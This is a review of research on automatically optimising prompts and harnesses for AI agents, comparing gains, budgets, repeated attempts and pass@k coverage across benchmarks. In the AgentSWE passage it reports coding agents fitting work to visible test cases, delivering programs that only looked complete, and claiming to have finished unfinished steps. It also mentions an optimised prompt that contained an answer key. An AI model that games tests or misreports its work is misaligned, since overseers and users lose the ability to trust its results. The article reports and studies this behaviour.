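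Optimisers that spent a larger share of their time reading evaluation results gained less, and optimisers asked for detailed transcripts in only 7 of the 111 runs. This seems at odds with Lee and colleagues' finding that full transcripts helped Meta-Harness, but they measured that benefit only on the search tasks, where transcript details are most useful. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that in their benchmarks, the result for each task was often enough to locate the fault. Neither study establishes how much transcripts help on new tasks.

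These results also help explain why Wang and colleagues found no gain on Terminal-Bench. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the best optimiser raised the agent's score on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks from 24% to about 46%. AutoSaddler raised its agent's score from 40% to 50%, and ReASearch, the optimiser without a fixed loop, went from 36% to 53% by improving only the prompt. Wang and colleagues' agents started at 63%. They suggest that the remaining failures may reflect the model's limits, and that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks it can solve. Agents that started lower gained more, but this pattern is only suggestive because the studies used different models, optimisers and test tasks.

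*AgentSWE* (October 2026) reports much less favourable results. In this benchmark, coding agents create, edit or optimise other agents to meet a written requirement, and the results are scored on hidden cases. The strongest coding agents averaged 19.1 for creating agents and 31.6 for editing them. In the optimisation part, none closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. The records include examples of coding agents fitting their work to the visible cases, delivering programs that looked complete but didn't work, and claiming to have finished steps that were unfinished according to their logs.

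The 5% is not directly comparable with the gains in HarnessOpt-Bench, because it measures progress towards a target rather than a perfect score. Even so, the contrast suggests that an optimiser that improves one simple seed may not improve every agent.

### Hidden tests for an agent without a benchmark

A company that builds a customer-service agent may have no benchmark, only a document that says what the agent should do. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a method in which one coding agent turns such a document into visible and hidden tests. A second coding agent edits the prompt and tool descriptions until the customer-service agent passes all the visible tests. The second coding agent can't open the storage area that holds the hidden tests.

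The visible tests usually cover the main case for each rule, and the hidden tests cover variations on it. A visible test might check that the agent verifies a customer's identity before cancelling an order. The hidden tests could reword the request, or use an order whose value is exactly at the refund limit. They can reveal that a prompt depends on the wording of the visible tests. However, the same model wrote both sets from the same document, so an error in its interpretation of a rule may appear in both.

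Rehan tried this on four specifications, three times each, and then again after adding new requirements. With the original specifications, 11 of 12 runs passed every visible test, and those 11 passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. With the revised specifications, only 7 of 12 runs passed every visible test, and those 7 passed 78% of the hidden tests on average, with a low of 51%. The 22-point gap between visible and hidden scores on the revised specifications may not all be overfitting, because the hidden tests include borderline cases by design and may be harder.

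The revised agents were also tested on rules from the original specification that still applied. They passed 97% of these tests, which the second coding agent had not seen while revising the prompts. Adding requirements therefore did little damage to the old behaviour, even when the revised agents handled the new requirements unreliably.

Rehan also checked whether the visible tests were good enough to guide the search. Another coding agent deliberately added faults to the finished prompt, such as letting the agent skip the identity check, and the program reran the visible tests. The tests caught between 86% and 100% of the faults, depending on the specification. In one of three runs, they missed a data-analysis agent that made up numbers, so they would not have led an optimiser to fix that fault.

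### Tuning by hand does the same harm

A person who changes a prompt, checks the test score and tries again is doing the same thing as an optimiser that searches on its test tasks. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), Tom Silver took ten problems from Miconic, a standard planning domain, and adjusted a prompt for GPT-4.1 until the model solved 80% of them. He then adjusted a prompt to make the model do worse, until it solved 30%.

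One of the prompts describes the model as an AI planner and includes an instruction to reason step by step and an example of the output format. The other, which scored 80%, contains an instruction to narrate a story in which the actions unfold. A reviewer who saw either prompt in a paper could not tell how much it had been tuned or how much difference the tuning had made.

Silver doesn't say how many versions he tried, and with only ten problems, much of the gap could be luck. Suppose every version had a true success rate of 55% and the errors were independent. On average, the best of ten versions would score 79% and the worst of another ten would score 31%. This strengthens his warning, because tuning on test tasks can produce an impressive score even if none of the changes has any effect.

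Over a long project, small changes can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Silver recommends tuning on validation tasks, reporting how this was done, stating what kind of new tasks the result should apply to, and using benchmarks whose test tasks are truly hidden. Nishanth Kumar, who commented on a draft, suggested also having a language model paraphrase the final prompt and reporting that version's score alongside the original's. If the score drops sharply, the original prompt may have scored well because of a lucky choice of words.

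## Would the same budget have done as well without optimisation?

An optimiser runs the agent hundreds of times before it returns a prompt. The same budget could instead be used to let the agent try each task several times and keep the best attempt. If that works as well, the optimiser's higher score shows only that extra attempts help. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, but a budget has several parts that are hard to convert into one another.

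### What goes into a budget

Lumer and colleagues report most of the costs of optimising their research agent, the one whose prompt ended up with an answer key:

| Part of the budget | In the research-agent study |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 240 per search |
| Target-model tokens | About 40 million per search |
| Proposer-model tokens | Everything GPT-5.5 read and wrote, which comes on top of the 40 million |
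| Candidates | Six new ones that reached full validation and, judging by the rollout count, about six that failed GEPA's quick test |
| Correctness feedback | Reference answers to 48 questions, plus the judging models' verdicts on citations |
| Human work | Writing the starting prompts, the scoring rules and the program that produces the feedback |
| Repeated and abandoned searches | Two more searches with other random seeds, and eight to compare kinds of feedback |

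Two methods can use the same amount of budget in one of these units and very different amounts in another. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave several optimisers the same rollout budget to improve a customer-service agent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. An average search cost $2 with GEPA and $112 with a hill-climbing optimiser that could also edit the code around the agent's tools. These figures cover only the target model's calls, so the cost of the proposer model doesn't explain the difference. Longer rollouts might explain it, or some searches might have ended before using their full budget.

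The expensive searches did not produce the best results. The hill-climbing optimiser gained 3.2 points on new tasks, while PRISM, the researchers' own optimiser, gained 14.9 points for $13 a search.

Most of the money usually goes on running and scoring the agent, according to the abstract of Victor Dibia's QCon AI talk *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026). Dibia, of Microsoft Research, draws on experience of shipping a commercial optimiser. The proposer model can still add substantially to the cost. In the experiments in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), testing prompts took most of the calls and tokens, but each call to the proposer model was longer and more expensive.

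### Five attempts at every task

Wang and colleagues compared two methods that rewrote the harness with two that only retried the tasks. Every method had five rollouts for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and started with the same minimal harness, whose only tool was a command line.

- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts and returns one of them.
- In sequential refinement, the harness also stays fixed, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
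- In harness evolution, an optimiser tries five versions of a single harness, each on every task.
- In harness scaling, a model rewrites the harness for one task at a time, after each attempt at that task.

In the first experiment, no method could use the benchmark's tests. The agent itself chose among the parallel attempts, and the other methods returned their last one. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

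| Without tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Harness evolution | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Harness scaling | 76.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

If half of the variation in outcomes comes from task difficulty, the difference between two of these averages has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Parallel sampling beats a single attempt by about that much and harness evolution by slightly more. Its half-point lead over harness scaling is too small to distinguish from chance.

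In the second experiment, the methods could use the tests. The agent or the optimiser learned whether each attempt had passed, and any attempt that passed could count as the final answer. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@5:

| With tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 69.9% | 75.9% | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 84.8 / 84.8% | 87.1 / 87.1% | 74.1 / 74.1% | 82.0 / 82.0% |
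| Sequential refinement | 83.1 / 90.4% | 85.4 / 93.3% | 62.1 / 77.6% | 76.9 / 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 73.0 / 83.2% | 78.6 / 89.3% | 57.4 / 64.6% | 69.7 / 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 83.1 / 89.9% | 82.0 / 88.8% | 61.5 / 78.2% | 75.5 / 85.6% |

The pass@1 figures are not all comparable. For parallel sampling, pass@1 counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, which is why its two figures are identical. For harness evolution, pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt with the chosen harness. Comparing 82.0% with 69.7% therefore means comparing five attempts with one.

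Pass@5 is a fairer comparison, and the optimiser still shows no advantage. If the revisions had improved the harness, five attempts with successive versions should have solved more tasks than five attempts with the original. Instead, the successive versions solved 79.0% of tasks, while the original solved 82.0%. The whole deficit comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With the other two models, harness evolution averages 86.3% and parallel sampling averages 86.0%, so rewriting the harness made no visible difference.

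The revisions were mostly sensible. In harness scaling, many recorded facts about one task, such as which version of a program to install or which file to back up before opening a database. Wang and colleagues point out that a competent agent can often rediscover such facts in a single attempt. The hardest tasks, which needed specialised reasoning, stayed unsolved.

Wang and colleagues did not count rewriting the harness towards the budget. They argue that a rewrite is small compared with a rollout and that counting it would only strengthen their conclusion. The second point is right for this experiment, because the methods that rewrote the harness did no better even though their rewriting was not counted.

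### Why the tests matter so much

Parallel sampling gained 14.4 points over a single attempt with the tests and 4.1 without them. The agent made the same number of attempts in both cases, so the difference comes from how the winner was chosen. One success in five is enough when the program that grades the task also identifies the successful attempt. Without the tests, the agent has to recognise its own success, and it often fails to.

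The same pattern held when Claude Opus 4.6's attempts per task doubled from five to ten. Parallel sampling's score rose from 84.8% to 88.7% with tests, but fell from 74.7% to 73.6% without them.

Most users don't have a program that can grade the agent's answers. Someone planning a trip from Detroit to San Diego can use a script to add up the prices and reject any plan over $3,000, but they have no right answer to check the whole plan against. Programmers often have tests for the code they want to fix, although passing those tests doesn't guarantee a correct fix. The scores from repeated attempts checked with tests are therefore a fair comparison for optimisers that use the same tests on the same tasks, but they overstate what repeated attempts would achieve for most users.

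### A prompt can be reused

The main argument for optimisation, which the comparison so far leaves out, is that the search for a better prompt happens only once and its result can serve thousands of tasks. Making five attempts per task takes about five times the compute on every future task.

This argument works only if the gain carries over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues found no average gain in a separate test on 34 unseen tasks. With ten versions of the harness instead of five, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0% in that test, against 63.3% with the starting harness, so there was no improvement to reuse. The research agent did keep a gain on new topics, so its costs make a better example.

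Its search used about 40 million target-model tokens. Before the search, a query took 146,000 tokens on average, and afterwards it took 193,100, or 32% more, because the agent retrieved more material. Suppose the alternative is to keep the starting prompt, make k attempts at every query and choose the best. If F is the cost of the search, c₀ the cost of a query with the old prompt and c₁ the cost with the new one, optimisation becomes the cheaper option after

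$$N=\frac{F}{k\,c_0-c_1}$$

queries. For two attempts, this is 40,000,000 / (292,000 − 193,100), or about 400 queries. The last column of the table is for a developer who runs three searches and keeps one prompt:

| Attempts per query with the old prompt | Tokens per query | Break-even after one search | Break-even after three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292,000 | about 400 queries | about 1,200 queries |
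| 3 | 438,000 | about 160 queries | about 490 queries |
| 5 | 730,000 | about 75 queries | about 220 queries |

A busy agent would pass any of these figures quickly. But the calculation assumes that k attempts with the old prompt would produce reports as good as one attempt with the new prompt, and nobody has measured this. If choosing well between two attempts with the old prompt would produce better reports than the new prompt does, passing 400 queries wouldn't show that the search was worthwhile. If even five attempts wouldn't match the new prompt, the search is worth more than the table shows.

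The calculation also assumes that choosing among the attempts uses no tokens, and its 40 million tokens exclude those used by the proposer and judging models. Lumer and colleagues measured the tokens per query on only six queries for each prompt, so the 32% is a rough figure. If the new prompt actually doubled the tokens per query, it would never use fewer tokens than two attempts. The calculation also assumes that the target model stays the same, since a new model may need a new search.

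The new prompt uses 47,100 more tokens per query than a single attempt with the old one. After about 850 queries, these extra tokens add up to more than the search used. But the agent's reports score higher, and in the six-query sample they took slightly less time (139 seconds instead of 160).

An optimised agent can cost less to run than a hand-built one. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on six benchmarks, the harnesses that HARNESSFLOW found cost $0.23 per task on average. Those from Meta-Harness cost $0.35, and hand-built harnesses cost between $0.40 and $0.56.

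### Games, where rewriting the harness paid off

Wang and colleagues suspected that harness changes had little room to help on Terminal-Bench, so they repeated the comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped at 1.15, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

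Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games. The starting point was VISTA, an existing harness for such games, with its memory switched off:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, standard coding agent | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| Refinement, VISTA without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Harness scaling, notes only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Harness scaling, notes, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

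With Claude Opus 4.8, the version that could revise everything beat VISTA without memory on 19 games and lost on four, so a few lucky games don't explain the result. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols. With notes only, it misread their shapes and was still on the second of six levels after more than 1,400 actions. With tools, it wrote a short program to read the pixels exactly, found that matching symbols could be rotated or reflected, and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

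The budgets were equal in game actions but not necessarily in computation. Thinking and running self-written programs don't count as actions, and the agents ran such programs 132 times per game with Claude Opus 4.8 and 197 times with GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, a program searched through possible moves before the agent made any. Searching this way is a legitimate way to save actions, but the result doesn't show that it saved tokens. Some of the benefit may also come from being able to write programs, which the fixed VISTA harness didn't offer during play.

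The second test used five games from EdgeBench, such as the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator. The agent writes a program that plays the game, submits it for scoring and improves it for 12 hours. In harness scaling, a model reviewed the harness after every three submissions or two hours, and this time counted towards the 12 hours. The table shows the best score so far, averaged over the five games and two runs:

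| | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, refinement | 44.4 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, harness scaling | 45.5 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4, refinement | 41.0 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4, harness scaling | 32.8 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 49.8 |

Harness scaling finished ahead in seven of the ten combinations of game and model. The margins were smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, but the time budget was stricter because it included the rewriting.

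In both tests, the harness adapted to one game by using feedback from that game. The agent that matched symbols wrote tools for individual levels, which would be useless in a different game. Each new game would need a new round of revision, just as it would need a new set of repeated attempts. The gains are therefore not evidence that an optimiser can find a prompt or harness worth reusing, though this doesn't matter to someone who wants the highest score in one game.

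### The winner can change with the budget

With GPT-5.4, refinement was eight points ahead after two hours and four points behind after twelve. Studies that stopped at those two times would have reached clear but opposite conclusions.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show this dependence for machine-learning models whose settings researchers choose by trial and error. Instead of reporting only the best score, they plot the expected best validation score after n trials. If F(v) is the share of trials that score at most v, and F(v⁻) is the share that score below v, the expected best is

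$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big(F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big)$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of n independent trials scores exactly v.

Suppose that each candidate from optimiser A has a true success rate of 62% or 66%, with equal probability. Optimiser B is more erratic: four in five of its candidates have a success rate of 50%, and the fifth reaches 75%. If the validation set is large enough to measure these rates exactly, the expected best scores are as follows:

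| Candidates tried | Optimiser A | Optimiser B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 66.0% | 72.3% |

A is better for up to four candidates, and B for five or more. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal between two text classifiers. A simple statistical model did better than a neural network when they tried fewer than about ten settings, but worse when they tried more.

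Estimating the curve from a limited number of trials introduces an error. The method in effect draws n scores from the observed ones and can draw the same score more than once, so with five observed scores and n = 5, it misses the best one 33% of the time. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimate is biased, usually downwards, and derived an unbiased one.

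Each candidate in a prompt optimiser's search builds on earlier results, so the candidates are not independent trials, and the natural unit to count is a complete search. Selection bias also inflates the best validation score more as n rises, so the curve should show test scores.

Zhao and colleagues' measure deals with both. They work out how many complete searches a given sum would buy, draw that many at random from the searches they ran (at most 16 per optimiser), pick the one with the best validation result and record its gain on test tasks. They repeat this to find the gain in an unlucky case, defined as the worst 5%. On the retail tasks, the hill-climbing optimiser's best search gained 23.0 points, slightly more than PRISM's best of 21.6. In the unlucky case, the hill-climbing optimiser lost 1.2 points and PRISM gained 10.1.

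Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, measured test scores directly at nine budgets. The tasks were seven sets of questions and short coding or writing problems, not agent tasks, and the target model was GPT-OSS-20B. These are the average scores for four of the six optimisers, by the number of target-model calls allowed:

| | 100 calls | 250 calls | 350 calls | 500 calls |
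|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 64.9% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| OPRO | 61.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| GEPA | 59.2% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 65.1% |

BudgetAPO is the researchers' own method, designed for small budgets. It uses 16 calls to estimate how noisy the scores are, then tests every candidate on the same 10 to 30 tasks. GEPA ranks last of the four at 100 calls but almost matches BudgetAPO at 500.

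GEPA scored low at small budgets mainly because it first tests the starting prompt on the full validation set, which took 300 calls on most of these benchmarks. With a budget of 250 calls, it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its 105 searches across five target models. A smaller validation set would have left calls for the search. Lumer and colleagues' GEPA search, with 24 validation tasks, found a better prompt within 240 rollouts. The low scores therefore reflect the size of the validation set as much as the algorithm.

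### What recent papers disclose

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that at most 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried. Recent optimiser papers often disclose more, but they count different things:

| | Limit on the search | Left out of the reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *No Loss, No Gain* | About 300 prompts for competing methods, 80 for its own | The proposer model's reasoning tokens |
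| Liu and colleagues | Target-model calls | Proposer-model calls |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rollouts | Proposer-model calls |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Rollouts | Rewriting the harness |
| Lumer and colleagues | Rollouts | Proposer-model and judging-model tokens |

All five leave out some or all of the proposer model's work, and the limits that Ursekar and colleagues enforced don't cover it either. This favours methods whose proposer processes and generates a lot of text between rollouts.

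Two papers come closer to a full account. *SEPO* (2026) plots accuracy on unseen examples at four budgets and reports tokens separately for the models that write prompts and those that carry out the tasks. *CEPO* (2026), which optimises teams of agents, lists the optimiser's calls, the agents' calls and the time each task takes after optimisation. With nearly equal budgets, its method scored 61.0% and the older optimiser PE2 57.4%. PE2 had scored 57.9% with a smaller budget, so too small a budget doesn't explain its lower score.

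When budgets differ, Dodge and colleagues suggest accepting the result if the method with the smaller budget wins. If the other method wins, its larger budget may be the reason. By this rule, the comparison in *No Loss, No Gain* is acceptable in terms of the number of prompts, because the paper allowed competitors more prompts than its own method.

A developer would also have to pay for failed searches, which are harder to account for. Zhao and colleagues planned up to 16 searches for each optimiser and benchmark but excluded those that failed for technical reasons, so some averages include fewer searches than planned. Liu and colleagues reran six of the 126 searches on their main target model, four because too many test answers were missing and two because the search had used too little of its budget.

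Human work is even harder to measure. Dodge and colleagues note that past experience with a popular method narrows the range of settings worth trying, often in ways nobody can quantify. A starting prompt that someone has refined over months, or an optimiser whose instructions already contain common remedies, also includes earlier work that is often hard to quantify.

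## Does optimisation add ability or make success more reliable?

When optimisation raises an agent's pass@1, the agent may be solving tasks it couldn't solve before, or it may be succeeding more often on tasks it already solved sometimes. For example, if its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 50 percentage points, even though the agent could already solve every task.

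Repeated attempts, the alternative to optimisation in the budget comparisons, can also help to tell these cases apart. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but in 64 independent attempts it has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of solving the task at least once.

### Counting the tasks within reach

The standard estimate of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If an agent makes n attempts at each of N tasks and succeeds cᵢ times on task i, then

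$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Putting the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead usually gives a result that is too low. For the 2% task, with 64 attempts, that formula gives 56% on average. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved at least once, which researchers call coverage.

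Pass@1 and coverage can rank two agents in opposite orders. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three tasks. Agent A solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and agent B with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per task, A solves 53% of the tasks on average and B solves 13%. With 20 attempts, A solves 67% and B solves 84%, because A still has almost no chance on the first task.

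### A test from reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32B model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

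Agents that use tools may be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained agent was slightly less accurate than the original on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but within 64 attempts it solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. It solved five questions that the original didn't, and failed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

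### Elicitation or expansion?

Kim and colleagues applied this test to harness optimisation. They call the result "elicitation" when the agent succeeds more often on tasks it already solved, and "expansion" when it solves a wider range of tasks at least once. Their optimiser, Meta-Harness, rewrites the whole harness and not just the prompt. They ran it with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer model and up to 40 candidates per search.

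They compared each optimised harness with the base harness it started from, and also with a stronger reference, which kept the base harness but used a larger model or more reasoning:

| | Text classification | HotpotQA | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort |
| Stronger reference | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort |
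| Base harness | A prompt with labelled examples | Two searches, then an answer | A loop of writing and running code |
| Test tasks | 412, from three datasets | 300 | 168 |
| Attempts per task | 64 | 128 | 128 |

The three classification datasets ask for a disease (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges (LawBench) and the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@64:

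| | 20B, base harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, base harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 82.1 / 95.8% | 84.7 / 94.8% | 85.1 / 95.8% |
| LawBench | 18.9 / 53.0% | 44.0 / 56.0% | 28.0 / 60.0% |
| USPTO | 6.3 / 28.0% | 9.6 / 32.0% | 16.9 / 35.0% |

On LawBench, optimisation raises the score by 25 points with one attempt but by only 3 points with 64. The optimised small model leads the larger one by 16 points at one attempt, falls behind at 11 attempts and trails by 4 points at 64.

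Most of the LawBench gain was elicitation, meaning more reliable success on tasks the base harness could already solve. The base harness solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. The optimised harness solved 49 of those, plus seven that the base harness never solved, but failed the other four. The 49 tasks solved by both account for 21 of the 25 points gained.

The seven new tasks still look like real expansion. They added 4.6 points to pass@1, which means the agent solved them about two-thirds of the time on average, after failing all 64 attempts at each with the base harness. USPTO also had seven new tasks, but the agent solved those only about 3% of the time, or once or twice in 64 attempts, so it may have been able to solve some of them with the base harness if given more attempts.

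Optimising a harness for the larger model had a similar effect. Its pass@1 on LawBench rose from 28.0% to 38.7%, while its pass@64 fell from 60% to 59%.

The models ran these attempts at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of words, so the attempts differed largely because the base harness drew new labelled examples each time and the optimised harness rebuilt its memory. The base harness's coverage therefore shows what the model can do with 64 different prompts, which provide more variety than one fixed prompt would. When Kim and colleagues built the optimised harness's memory once and reused it, LawBench pass@1 barely changed, but pass@64 fell to 53%, level with the base harness.

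### A document that the base harness never found

The clearest case of expansion is a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The base harness used its second search to restate the question. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the article on George Litto, the producer, and the agent reported that the producer was not mentioned. The optimised harness instead searched for the name found by the first search. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the agent answered correctly in 122.

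No success in 128 attempts means, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate was below about 2.3%. An increase from there to 95% is, in practice, an expansion of what the agent can do. The model's own ability didn't have to grow, since it could use the article as soon as a better search supplied it. In the classification tasks, the harness mainly changes how the model uses information it already has, so the harness has fewer chances to make new tasks possible by supplying missing information.

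AppWorld provides broader evidence. This table shows how many of the hard tasks each system solved at least once in 128 attempts. For the optimised harnesses, it gives the results of two separate searches:

| | 41 hard HotpotQA questions | 63 hard AppWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base harness | 29 | 52 |
| Optimised harnesses | 29 and 30 | 56 and 58 |
| Stronger reference | 32 | 58 |

On AppWorld, each search enabled the model to solve at least four more hard tasks. The reference, which is the same model with more reasoning, also solved 58, so the model could already solve about as many hard tasks when it reasoned for longer.

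### Hard tasks favour the stronger model

No selected harness beat the stronger reference on the hard tasks of either benchmark, at any number of attempts. The combined scores for all tasks don't show this. Across all 300 HotpotQA questions, the 8B model beat the 32B model at one attempt with either optimised harness, and with one of them it still led at 128 attempts.

To check whether Meta-Harness had picked the wrong candidate, Kim and colleagues tested all 40 harnesses from one HotpotQA search. Every one stayed below the 32B model on hard questions throughout. The selected harness had the highest pass@1 on those questions but not the highest pass@128, so choosing by average score lost some coverage.

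They then ran a new search with more hard questions. Pass@1 on the hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%. The number solved within 128 attempts stayed at 30. In a separate comparison, harnesses that could make 12 model calls and 12 searches per question covered no more questions than harnesses limited to four calls and two searches.

The pattern is consistent, but the margin on HotpotQA is only two questions. With an optimised harness, a different target model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the base harness.

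### A rule about the length of labels

Kim and colleagues also tried the classification harness on three new datasets, FiNER (financial terms), GoEmotions (emotions) and Banking77 (bank customers' requests), giving it labelled examples from each. With 64 attempts, the optimised harness scored 6, 8 and 11.3 points lower than the base harness, respectively. It led slightly on FiNER and GoEmotions with one attempt, but both leads were gone with two.

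Its code explains part of the failure. The harness chooses among three prompts by looking at the labels in the examples:

```
if the average label is longer than 40 characters:
    use the prompt that compares similar examples
else if there are at least 30 labels:
    use the prompt that lists all the labels
else:
    use a plain classification prompt
```

The rule probably separates the three original datasets, although it doesn't name any dataset. USPTO's labels are long chemical formulas, LawBench has many charges, and Symptom2Disease has only 22 diseases. The prompt for long lists of labels allows several answers separated by semicolons, which suits LawBench because a defendant can face more than one charge.

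Banking77 also has many short labels, so it gets the same prompt, although each request has exactly one correct label. One customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States." The agent answered with two labels, one for ordering a card and one for support in the customer's country. Only the second was correct, so the answer failed. More attempts help little because the harness builds this fault into every prompt. Going from four to eight attempts raised the optimised harness's coverage only from 79.3% to 80.1%, while the base harness covered about 90%.

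The transfer test by Lee and colleagues used a different harness and measured only single attempts, but its results on these three datasets follow a similar pattern. Their harness scored higher than a prompt containing 32 examples on FiNER and GoEmotions, but lower on Banking77 (82.7% against 86.0%).

### When the scorer ranked the models backwards

These comparisons mean little if the scorer rejects correct answers. HotpotQA's usual scorer, exact match, requires the agent's answer to be the same as the reference answer. When asked which of two bands formed first, Qwen3-32B replied "Marcy Playground was formed first." The reply scored zero because the reference answer was "Marcy Playground".

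This happened often enough that exact match ranked the 32B model below the 8B model at one attempt. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a scorer that accepts a longer reply if it contains the reference answer and a judging model confirms that it is correct. The new scorer ranked the 32B model higher. AppWorld's scorer had similarly ranked GPT-OSS-120B below GPT-OSS-20B, because it failed agents that did everything correctly but also returned an unrequested answer. Accepting those attempts put GPT-OSS-120B ahead.

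Both models had made 128 attempts at each question, so the wrong ranking on HotpotQA wasn't due to too few attempts. Under exact match, an optimiser could have put the small model further ahead just by telling it to give short answers. Kim and colleagues used the corrected scorers for all their comparisons. The main results held when they repeated the searches with these scorers guiding the optimiser. The gains still shrank with more attempts, and the stronger references still led on hard tasks.

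### Guesses, missed successes and a single optimiser

An agent can eventually get some answers right by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. An untrained model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. For any task with a nonzero chance of success, pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025).

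Kim and colleagues checked for guessing at four and eight attempts, where both harnesses did far better than random labels. At 64 attempts, random guessing among the 22 diseases would solve 94.9% of the Symptom2Disease tasks at least once, about the same as either harness, and guessing on FiNER would solve more than 99%. The models weren't guessing at random, but coverage at 64 attempts is weak evidence of ability on these datasets. The finding that the optimised harness failed to transfer doesn't depend on that coverage, because the harness was already behind on all three new datasets at four attempts.

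Guessing is a much smaller problem for LawBench, where the answer is a set of charges, and for AppWorld, where the agent has to leave several applications in the right state. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the original model solved, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning.

Too few attempts cause the opposite error. After 64 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, so a task that seems newly solved may have been within reach before. The agent's success rate on newly solved tasks is therefore better evidence of added ability than the number of those tasks.

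The study also covers only one optimiser, Meta-Harness, with three searches per benchmark, and the target models are small or open-weight. Meta-Harness chose harnesses by average success, so the search did not reward solving a new task once. Kim and colleagues suggest that future optimisers should reward successes on hard tasks that no earlier candidate has solved, and keep candidates that solve different tasks. Such an optimiser might expand coverage more.

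Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at the procedural faults their coding harnesses fixed. They call an optimised harness a "compensation layer" that helps a model apply abilities it already has.

### Solved once, or solved reliably?

Researchers don't agree on how to measure capability. Zhai and colleagues count a task as within an agent's capability if the agent would succeed at least once given unlimited attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the average success rate as capability and success in every run as reliability.

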